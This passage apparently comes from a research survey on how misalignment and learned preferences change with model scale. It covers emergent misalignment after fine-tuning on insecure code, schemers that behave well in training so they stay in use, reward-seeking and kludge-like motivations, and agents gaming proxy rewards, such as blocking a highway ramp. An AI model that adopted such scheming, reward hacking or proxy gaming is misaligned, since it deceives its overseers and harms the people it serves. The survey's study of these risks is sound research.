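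In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. The training examples fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the broader rule "act harmfully", so prompts unrelated to code test which rule the model learned.

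In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both copies complete 240 unfinished sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

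A judge model scored each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. The effect is the average score after secure training minus the average after insecure training, which removes any harm that fine-tuning on code does by itself. The researchers ran most of the models twice with different random seeds. These are nine of them:

| Model | Parameters | Effect in run 1 | Effect in run 2 |
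|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 |
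| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant effect in both runs. Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and effect was 0.67. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that the two models with the strongest effects, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, could account for this correlation. GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate, and the researchers counted all the parameters of models that use only some of them at a time. Size was not the only influence, because the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models gave different results.

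### Whether small models are immune

Schreiber and Goldstein's results for insecure code suggest a threshold at around 200 billion parameters, but other researchers have produced the effect in much smaller models. In its review of earlier work, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 experiments of Turner and colleagues and of Soligo and colleagues found the effect across model families and scales. Turner and colleagues trained their models on incorrect advice. Some of these experiments used adapters of rank 1, the smallest change LoRA can make to a layer.

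The type of training data explains much of the difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models they fine-tuned became significantly more misaligned. They also cite Chua and colleagues, who found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after medical data. The rate for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical data was between 0% and 9%. Small models can therefore become misaligned too, but larger ones were affected more. The correlation with size in Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiment was 0.90, higher than for code.

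Part of the medical result may reflect the training task. Many of the 240 sentences concern harm and safety, which reckless medical advice teaches directly. Domingues and colleagues use a stricter definition of emergent misalignment, in which both the prompt and the harmful content must fall outside the subject of the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and removed test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with harmless answers. These models showed almost no effect, so the test questions alone do not explain the misalignment.

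They found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment can differ in which behaviours changed, such as deception, discrimination or dangerous advice. A correlation between model size and the overall rate may therefore combine several trends. However, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, and the effects in Schreiber and Goldstein's table often varied considerably between runs.

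Other training methods give a clearer trend. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studies a method in which a model learns repeatedly from its own outputs. For harmful requests, the researchers added the fixed cue "Excellent" to the information that guided this learning. Across six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the rise in misalignment grew steadily with size. The proposed reason is that larger models respond more strongly to their context, so the cue changes their outputs more and gives a stronger training signal. The smallest models also already complied with harmful requests more often, which left them less room to get worse.

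### Why training reaches the broad rule

In checkpoints that Schreiber and Goldstein saved during training, the models usually learned the narrow rule first. For insecure code, the affected models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant, so stopping there would have kept most of the coding skill without the broader change. This delay resembles the delayed change of rule in the grokking experiments. For medical advice, misalignment appeared after about 39% of the training progress, and stopping early could not prevent it without leaving much of the task unlearned.

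Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied this question mostly in Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. Misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. They tried different learning-rate schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the broad harm, but found none that was meaningfully better. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. In the odds calculation, the broad rule may take fewer bits for a model that already has a general concept of harmful behaviour.

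What the model learned before the harmful fine-tuning also left some questions more exposed to misalignment than others. Zhang and colleagues compared scores on individual questions and found an average correlation of about 0.3 between the pretrained model and the misaligned one. They could also predict 20% to 50% of the variation in scores from the internal activations that each question produced before the harmful training.

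If misalignment increases as training loss falls, it may also correlate with model size partly because larger models fit the harmful examples more closely in the same number of steps. Schreiber and Goldstein chose each model's learning rate by a standard rule for its size, which may not have made the models learn equal amounts. It would be better to compare models of different sizes at the same training loss.

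### Predicting which values change together

Fine-tuning a model towards a good value can also change its other values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (October 2026) tried to predict these side effects before training. They took 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models and fine-tuned four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. They then placed each model in scenarios where two values conflicted.

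If a is how well the model followed some other value before fine-tuning and a′ is how well it did afterwards, the effect on that value is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives G = 0.5, because it closes half of the gap to 1, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives G = −0.5. The researchers had enough data on 49 values to compare training on preferences between pairs of answers with training on example answers.

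Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other, with a rank correlation with G of 0.05. The best methods used the model's internal activations, for instance by comparing its average activations for answers that support a value and answers that oppose it. Their correlation with G was 0.45, compared with a maximum of about 0.89 for any symmetric measure. A developer who assumes that two values are related because their descriptions sound alike would therefore often be wrong about how a model generalizes.

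Model size had little effect on how the models related values to one another. Liu and colleagues calculated the similarity of every pair of values within each fine-tuned model and compared the results across models. With preference training, the rank correlation was 0.92 between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo models and 0.93 between the 8- and 30-billion-parameter Qwen models. This fits the evidence that different networks increasingly represent the same things as similar. But the range of sizes is narrow, and it ends well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect from fine-tuning on insecure code.

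### How this compares with the shift to linguistic rules

Larger Pythia models preferred newspapers more strongly, and training on reckless medical advice affected larger models more. In both cases, as in MSGS, larger models relied more on something they had learned in pretraining and less on the details of the new examples when generalizing. This helped in MSGS because the linguistic rule was the correct one. In emergent misalignment, the more abstract rule is the harmful one, so the same tendency makes the model worse. A larger model that had learned "write insecure code only when asked for code" would have generalized less abstractly and more safely.

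The Deep Value Benchmark and Tülu 3 do not show the shift. One reason may be that the MSGS researchers increased the amount of pretraining text, while most comparisons here are between models that differ mainly in number of parameters. Another may be that "surface" and "abstract" do not describe the choices well. The word "the" is easier to detect than the form of a main verb, but there is no similar difference between a preference for adaptable products and a preference for avoiding harm.

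MSGS also measured how many disambiguating examples it took to change a model's rule. None of the experiments on values measured this at several model sizes, so they can't show whether larger models hold an unwanted value more firmly or give it up more easily. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest, as future work, fine-tuning models to follow the deeper value. Researchers could directly measure how easily models of different sizes give up an unwanted value by doing this with several sizes from one family and replacing a small share of the ambiguous choices with ones that separate the value from the trait.

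## How far trends in small models predict large ones

Most experiments so far used models much smaller than the ones developers now deploy, so their results matter for future systems only if trends carry over to larger scales. Researchers who have measured a preference at several scales can fit a curve and extrapolate it to a larger model. The accuracy of that forecast depends on what they measured, how they varied scale and how many models they had.

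### Changes in training data at two scales

The strongest evidence that small models predict large ones concerns loss. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained a language model with 57 million parameters and another with 760 million on each of ten collections of text. Six collections came from single sources, such as books or scientific articles, and four came from selection methods, one of which picked the text that hurt performance most. The larger model had about 13 times the parameters and processed about 13 times as much text, so it used about 175 times the compute.

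They then measured each model's loss on six test sets and checked how well the small model's losses across the ten collections predicted the large model's. R² is the share of variation in the large model's loss explained by a straight-line fit to the small model's loss.

| Test set | What it contains | R² |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web text | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible ending | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 0.97 |
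| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 0.97 |
| The Pile | Mixed text | 0.89 |
| SQuAD | Questions about a given passage | 0.65 |

On SQuAD, about a third of the variation remained unexplained. With the smallest models, which used 370 times less compute than the largest, the correlation weakened on SQuAD and TriviaQA but stayed high on the other four. The size of the main gap is slightly uncertain, because the appendix describes the small model as having 80 million parameters and using 85 times less compute.

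On HellaSwag, some small models scored no better than guessing, but their losses still closely tracked the large model's. Forecasts about individual pieces of text were less robust. Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to choose pretraining text for the 760-million-parameter model. The benefit started to shrink once the small model used about a quarter of the large model's compute, although the chosen text still beat a random selection.

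These results are close to a best case for predicting large models from small ones. Both models learned from the same collections, and the experiment measured only which collection gives a lower loss. Fitting the straight line also required runs at both scales, so a developer with only small models would learn the likely order of the collections but not the large model's loss on any of them. The R² values are high partly because the collections were so different, since including deliberately bad text makes the order easier to predict. None of the six test sets was a disambiguating test.

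### Training settings that change the answer

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that even the ranking of training datasets can depend on the learning rate. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a public web dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original gave better results at one common learning rate, while the version with fewer duplicates did better at a slightly higher one.

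They explain this with an approximation for a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the change in test loss is roughly

−η × a + η² × b / 2,

where a measures how well the training text points the model in the right direction and b measures how sharply the loss curves along the way. Suppose one dataset has a = 1 and b = 2, and another has a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. At η = 0.1, the first lowers the loss more (0.09 against 0.078). At η = 0.5, the second does (0.35 against 0.25).

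A very small learning rate makes the second term negligible. With a rate at least 30 times lower than usual, the small model's ranking of 23 datasets had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers had tuned the larger model's settings separately for each dataset.

This remedy may not work for preferences, because the learning rate can change which rule a model learns. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate, 76.5% of the resulting misalignment disappeared, while the model kept 97.7% of the coding skill. A small model trained at a low learning rate could therefore learn a narrow rule where a large model trained at the default rate learns a broad one.

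### Reversals and thresholds beyond the measured range

A trend can reverse just beyond the largest model tested. Accuracy fell as models grew on the Inverse Scaling Prize's 11 winning tasks, but when researchers tested the larger PaLM models, it kept falling on only four.

Emergent misalignment is another example. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Dickson and colleagues, who studied models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger ones were, if anything, less misaligned after harmful fine-tuning (r = −0.63, p = 0.07). But with insecure code, the largest effects came from models with about 200 billion parameters or more, which extending that trend would not predict. The trend was not statistically significant, so misalignment could also be flat at small sizes and rise later.

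Some thresholds follow from how networks use their capacity. In Huang and colleagues' example, networks learn nothing about the rare task until they reach width ten, so a researcher could not predict the threshold from the nine earlier measurements, which are all zero. To forecast it, the researcher would need to know how often each task appears and how much each feature contributes.

### Jumps created by the metric

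Other apparent thresholds come from how researchers score answers. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many reported examples result from the choice of metric.

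Suppose a model's average loss per token falls smoothly with its number of parameters N, as (N/c)^α for some constant c and a negative α. The probability of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α).

If a task requires L correct tokens in a row and errors are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer is p^L. This table uses invented values, with c at 1 billion, α at −0.5 and L at 5:

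| Parameters | Chance that one token is right | Average number right out of five | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4% | 0.2 | 0.00001% |
| 1 billion | 37% | 1.8 | 0.7% |
| 10 billion | 73% | 3.6 | 21% |
| 100 billion | 90% | 4.5 | 61% |

The last column seems to show an ability that appears suddenly between 1 and 10 billion parameters, although the model improves steadily throughout. A small test set makes the change look even more sudden, because with 100 questions, the 1-billion-parameter model has about an even chance of scoring exactly zero.

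Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the metric by having GPT-3 models multiply and add. As the models got larger, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes tens of thousands of combinations, so some sudden jumps would appear by chance.

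Tests of preference can have the same problem. Suppose the log odds in favour of the intended rule average −3 in the smallest model, and this average rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in scale. Suppose also that the log odds have a standard deviation of 1 across test examples. If each model gives its more probable answer, the first three models follow the intended rule on 0.1%, 2% and 16% of examples. A straight line through those shares predicts 22% for the fourth model, when the true figure is 50%, whereas a straight line through the average log odds predicts the fourth model's average exactly. Researchers forecasting a preference should therefore record the probability a model assigns to each rule's answer, as well as the answer it chooses.

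Better metrics do not remove every jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that they do. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions improved abruptly once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The improvement was abrupt both in accuracy and in two continuous measures, including the probability of the correct answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) finds discontinuous changes using continuous measurements of the models' internals. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), some jumps remain because results fall into two separate groups depending on the random seed, as in the experiments where 79 transformers split between two grammatical rules. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from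 October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that combining easy and hard questions into one score can make performance appear to jump at a certain model size, even when scores on each group improve smoothly. It considers a claim of emergence stronger if the jump persists across different metrics, prompts and subsets of questions, and if researchers can identify a mechanism behind it.

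### Several things changing at once

Released models usually differ in pretraining text as well as size. Mayilvahanan et al. (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that the pretraining data and the tokenizer determined how a model's loss on one dataset related to its loss on another, while model size and even major differences in architecture had little effect. An apparent size trend across models trained on different text may therefore be mostly due to differences in the text.

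Training after pretraining also affects how models respond. Fine-tuning on insecure code affected DeepSeek-V3.1 about twice as much as its base version, which is the same size. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models with better initial alignment scores lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60). Initial scores did not predict the gap between insecure and secure training (r = −0.15), so well-aligned models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. If the larger models in a comparison have had more alignment training, that sensitivity could be mistaken for an effect of size.

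### Too few scales and too few families

Even a perfectly designed experiment gives an imprecise forecast if it covers few scales. Suppose researchers fit a straight line to a preference at n scales, where xᵢ is the logarithm of each scale and x̄ is their average. The standard error of a forecast for a new model at x₀ is

s × √[1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²],

where s is the typical distance between the measurements and the line. With four scales, each ten times the last, a forecast one step further has a standard error of 1.58s. Four points also give a poor estimate of s itself, so a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side. If s is 5 percentage points, the forecast is accurate only to within 34 points either way. Measuring eight scales across the same range would cut that to about 17. Both figures assume that the line stays straight, and Mueller and Linzen's fine-tuning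 runs sometimes varied by twice as much.

A correlation across families can be just as uncertain. The correlation of 0.67 that Schreiber and Goldstein found between model size and the effect of insecure code rests on 13 models. Fisher's method for the uncertainty of a correlation r converts it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Here z is 0.81 and its standard error is 0.32, so the 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 1.43. Converted back to correlations, this is 0.19 to 0.89. Leaving out GPT-4o and keeping the same correlation would widen it to between 0.16 and 0.90.

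This calculation treats the 13 models as independent. In fact, the open models come from only four families, and models in a family share much of their training data and methods. One way to allow for this is to repeat the calculation with a smaller effective number of models:

| Effective number of independent models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.67 |
|---|---|
| 13 | 0.19 to 0.89 |
| 8 | −0.07 to 0.93 |
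| 5 | −0.52 to 0.98 |

Nobody has estimated how many of the models in this dataset count as independent, but if the number is 8 or fewer, the data are compatible with no relationship between size and effect. Fisher's method also assumes that sizes and effects are roughly normally distributed, but here a few very large models have most of the influence. The correlation of 0.90 for medical advice is more secure, since its confidence interval would be about 0.67 to 0.97 with 12 independent models. However, it is based on many of the same models and families.

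### A procedure for a credible forecast

These failures suggest how to design a forecast that would deserve some confidence:

1. Vary either the number of parameters or the amount of training data, and hold the other fixed. A developer who always increases both by a set rule can follow that rule instead, but the forecast then applies only to that rule.
2. Train every model on the same text with the same tokenizer and the same later training. Tune the learning rate at each scale, and keep the test examples out of the training data.
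3. Train several models at each scale from different random seeds, and report every result as well as the average.
4. Use disambiguating tests, with control tasks to check that each model can use both features. Record probabilities as well as choices.
5. Hold out the largest scale. Fit the curve to the smaller ones, then publish a forecast with an interval before testing the largest model.
6. Compare the forecast's error with that of a simple guess, such as no change from the largest model measured so far. Then repeat the experiment with another model family.

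Several studies meet some of these conditions:

| Study | What increased | Same training text at each scale | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues, language models | Parameters and text together | Same ten collections | No |
| Warstadt and colleagues | Pretraining text, with parameters fixed above 10 million words | Same sources, except for the public model | Three models for each amount |
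| Mueller and Linzen, own models | Parameters | Yes | Fine-tuning only |
| Michaelov and Bergen | Parameters and text, separately | Yes | No |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Parameters, across families | Fine-tuning text only | Two runs for most models |

None of these researchers published a forecast for a held-out scale before testing it. Warstadt and colleagues' experiment is the closest to the procedure for preferences, because it also had control tasks and disambiguating tests. Its evidence is weakest at the largest scale, where the only model was the public RoBERTa.

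Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, came closer to testing a prediction. Earlier work had found that word probabilities from larger Pythia and GPT-2 models are worse than those from smaller models at predicting how long people spend reading each word. Some researchers suspected that the larger models had memorised the reading passages. Oh and colleagues therefore trained three models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on the same 20.9 billion tokens, which contained no more than 11 consecutive tokens from any passage. The larger models still predicted reading times less well in all five datasets.

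The direction of the trend was known in advance, so this experiment could have contradicted it. However, the researchers were checking an existing trend with smaller models rather than predicting how a larger one would behave, and they trained only one model of each size. They also showed why step 2 matters. When they deliberately fine-tuned the models on the reading passages, the trend with size steepened because the larger models learned more from the same exposure. Test examples that leak into the training data can therefore exaggerate a real trend.

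## From feature preferences to the goals of future systems

In CoinRun, the agent learned a cue, the right-hand end of the level, that worked as a goal. But most of the measured trends with scale concern which cue a model uses to label a sentence or a picture. Extending them to the goals of future agents requires three assumptions. The first is that goals work like features, so that a system settles on one candidate and applies it consistently in new situations. The second is that reinforcement learning leaves the pretrained preference among the candidates roughly unchanged. The third is that the small models already contain the goals that matter in the large ones, because the trends cannot show a preference for an option that none of the measured models had.

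### Whether language models have consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for something like goals in 23 language models. They drew pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer. If a model's choices are consistent, a single list of numbers, called utilities, can reproduce them. The researchers gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), then fitted these numbers so that

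P(model chooses x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]).

If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The formula fitted more capable models better, and those models produced fewer cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the most capable models produced one in less than 1%. More capable models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to pretraining on largely the same text. They were less favourable to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, although the researchers add that this does not show present models resisting changes to their values.

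These comparisons mostly used scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to measure scale, and they covered models from many developers. The trends therefore cannot show whether the differences between models came from parameter count, pretraining data or later training.

A single ranking with some noise rules out cycles and also limits how often a model can make each choice. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this on seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. For nearly every combination of model and dataset, the violations were too large for any single noisy ranking to explain. A mixture of several rankings, as if the model picked one at random for each answer, often predicted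 the choices better.

The number of rankings did not fall steadily as models got larger. Between Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters and Gemma 4 with 31 billion, it fell from 1.9 to 1.0 on dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, but rose from 1.0 to 3.1 on which of two jokes is funnier. OLMo 3, with 7 billion parameters, needed nearly five rankings to compare the populations of cities. City populations are matters of fact, so several rankings may reflect patchy knowledge as well as competing values.

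In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave models the same choices while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no such task. The broad order of outcomes held up, but the rate at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. In a separate test of preferences between countries, changing the task significantly altered the choices of Llama 3.1 8B in 15 of 60 comparisons, and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, in 33. Five models are weak evidence for a trend, and a model that chooses more firmly will show significant shifts more easily, but the trade-offs these models made did not become fixed with scale.

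Even a stable ranking of outcomes may not affect the quality of a model's work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these utilities predicted about 94% of held-out choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. Judge models compared entries without seeing the outcomes. Entries for outcomes the model ranked high beat entries for outcomes it ranked low 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

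The models could have done better, because entries written with an added instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. The models may not have treated the sponsor's promise as real, but what the prize would fund made some difference: entries written for harmful causes won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. The CoinRun agent's proxy directly controlled its movements. A ranking that predicts a model's answers about outcomes but not the quality of its work is much less like a goal, and trends in such rankings are a poor guide to trends in goals.

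### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A system that has learned the wrong goal should make errors that point the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this to separate the pursuit of a wrong goal from failures that serve no goal. In most experiments, they put the same task to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

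Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is right, so its incoherence is 1. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this bias-variance split based on probabilities.

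Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

Size had a less regular effect. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate on all questions, while variance shrank more slowly on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers of several sizes to copy, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned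 to pursue it reliably over many steps. The researchers expect the failures of advanced systems to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Critics object to the measure. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias counts as highly incoherent. These invented figures show the problem:

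| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Large | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 63% |

The large model is more consistent and more accurate than the small one, but its incoherence is higher. RobertM adds that incoherence stayed flat or fell with size in most of the experiments, and that the small networks in the search task were biased because they lacked ability, which is not evidence that they had the wrong goal. A reply from the paper's side agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

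The result on reasoning length has another possible explanation. The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one. Answers would then vary more after longer reasoning because of the questions, whichever model answered them. The post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a single incoherence score combines failures that have different causes and remedies.

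Hägele and colleagues note that part of a model's bias can come from a gap between the training objective and what the designers intended. They believe their tasks had little of this bias, but worry that it would dominate as other errors shrink where the objective is poorly specified. Their measurements therefore leave out the case that matters most for ambiguous training data. For example, an agent that ran to the end wall every time would show almost pure bias on levels where the coin had been moved.

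### How reinforcement learning selects motivations

Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour regardless of the reason for it. The behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris published in 2025, predicts an AI system's motivations from how much reward they lead to in training and how plausible they were beforehand. It describes the system in terms of cognitive patterns, which are pieces of internal processing that influence some of the system's actions. Training gives a pattern more influence when the actions it leads to earn reward.

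Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motivation that could all earn close to the maximum:

- Fitness-seekers aim for reward, for selection by the training process, or for something close to these, as an end in itself.
- Schemers aim for a later result, such as long-term power, and perform well in training because this keeps them in use.
- Kludges combine many narrower drives, such as hard-coding the answers to tests and flattering the user, which together earn as much reward.

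The three families behave almost identically in training, so the rewards are ambiguous data about motivation, and which family emerges depends on the prior. Redwood Research gives some reasons to expect one prior over another. Training reinforces a single goal that applies to every task in more situations than it reinforces a narrow drive, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. Schemers also need extra reasoning about when good behaviour serves their long-term goal, and the parts of that reasoning that training never uses may weaken, which favours fitness-seekers over schemers. Nobody has measured the strength of either effect in a large model.

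Different fitness-seekers can be just as hard to tell apart. One might aim for the total reward on a task and another for only the rewards that follow its current action. If training gives a single reward at the end, as is usual for language models, the two amounts are equal, so training cannot separate them.

Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. The model also leaves out reflection, which could turn out to be the main influence, since a system that deliberates about its own motivations might revise them. Motivations may also change after training as copies of a system exchange information and keep memories, much as culture has shaped human motivations beyond what evolution selected.

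Scale could matter at several points in this account. A larger model knows more about how developers train and evaluate models, so it can reason about reward more successfully. The argument about predicting the evaluator depends on this assumption. More pretraining text may change which motivations are plausible at the start. Reinforcement learning on more tasks gives broad motivations more chances to earn reward.

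A toy model from 2026 works out the effect of adding tasks. It divides an agent's attempts into those that reason explicitly about reward and those that rely on skills specific to the task. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, and s_R and s_L are the average rewards of the two kinds, the agent's average reward is

p × s_R + (1 − p) × s_L.

Training raises p when s_R is larger than s_L, but only slowly if p is small, because rare attempts provide few rewarded examples. Meanwhile, the local skill improves and the gap between s_R and s_L closes. If reward-seeking carries over between tasks and local skills do not, adding tasks changes the outcome, because every task then pushes p up.

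In a simplified version, suppose reward-seeking attempts earn 0.8 on every task, local skill starts at 0.2, reward-seeking carries over fully between tasks, and both p and the local skill learn at the same rate. If p starts at 1%, reward-seeking becomes the more common approach when there are more than about 30 tasks. If p starts at 0.1%, it takes about 260. A rarer motivation therefore needs training on proportionally more tasks to take over, and with too few tasks it never does.

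The toy model treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and assumes that transfer between tasks adds up linearly. These assumptions are untested, but if the threshold is real, a developer who measured preferences after training on 50 tasks would see no sign of what happens at 500.

Evidence is mixed on whether later training changes the preferences a model learned in pretraining. Trhlik and colleagues cite work suggesting that it mostly changes the style and first few words of responses, and leaves dispositions from pretraining largely intact. But instruction tuning made the smallest PaLM model markedly more sycophantic. Long reinforcement learning on many tasks could change preferences more than either kind of evidence shows.

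### Proxy behaviour in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested directly how agents' behaviour changes as they become more capable. They trained agents in four simulations on nine flawed rewards, varied the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and measured both the proxy reward and the true one. In these four cases, larger networks did the following:

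| Simulation | True objective | Proxy reward | What larger networks did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars merging onto a highway | Short commutes and smooth driving | High average speed | Stopped the controlled cars on the ramp so that they never merged |
| Epidemic policy | Balance health, economic and political costs | Ignores political costs | Imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of infection |
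| Insulin dosing | Low cost of treatment | Low health risk | Gave more insulin, which reduced risk but cost more |
| The video game Riverraid | High score | Survive while shooting little | Flew more skilfully and scored more points |

The true reward fell as networks grew for five of the nine proxies, and the fall was sudden for four of these. On the highway, small networks slowed the traffic slightly and merged. Above a certain size, networks blocked the ramp, which raised the average speed because most cars were already on the highway, but left the blocked passengers stuck. Most of the proxies that caused trouble were clearly positively correlated with the true reward, so checking the correlation in advance would not have been enough to catch them.

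Other kinds of capability also affected the true reward. When the Riverraid reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, adding parameters did not lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward without raising the proxy.

These agents' reward favoured the proxy outright, as labels with predictable errors do, so they did not learn from ambiguous data. They also had no pretraining. The larger networks may therefore have found a better way to earn the reward without having different preferences from the small ones. The result is still evidence against extrapolating from small networks to large ones, because nothing the small networks did on the highway resembled blocking the ramp. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety.

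They also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector did poorly in at least one of the five cases. A different response is to limit how hard a system optimises a flawed objective, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that discuss this.

### The case for extrapolating and the case against

Extrapolation looks most reasonable under the behavioral selection model's assumptions. If several motivations earn the same reward, which one a model learns depends on its prior, and in MSGS more pretraining text shifted that prior gradually and in a consistent direction. Larger models also have more similar utilities and make more similar judgements about which inputs belong together, so the prior may depend more on the world's text than on details of one developer's model. If later training mostly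 affects style, much of this prior would survive it. Even an imprecise forecast, such as that larger models need fewer disambiguating examples to stop relying on a proxy, would help a developer decide how many to include.

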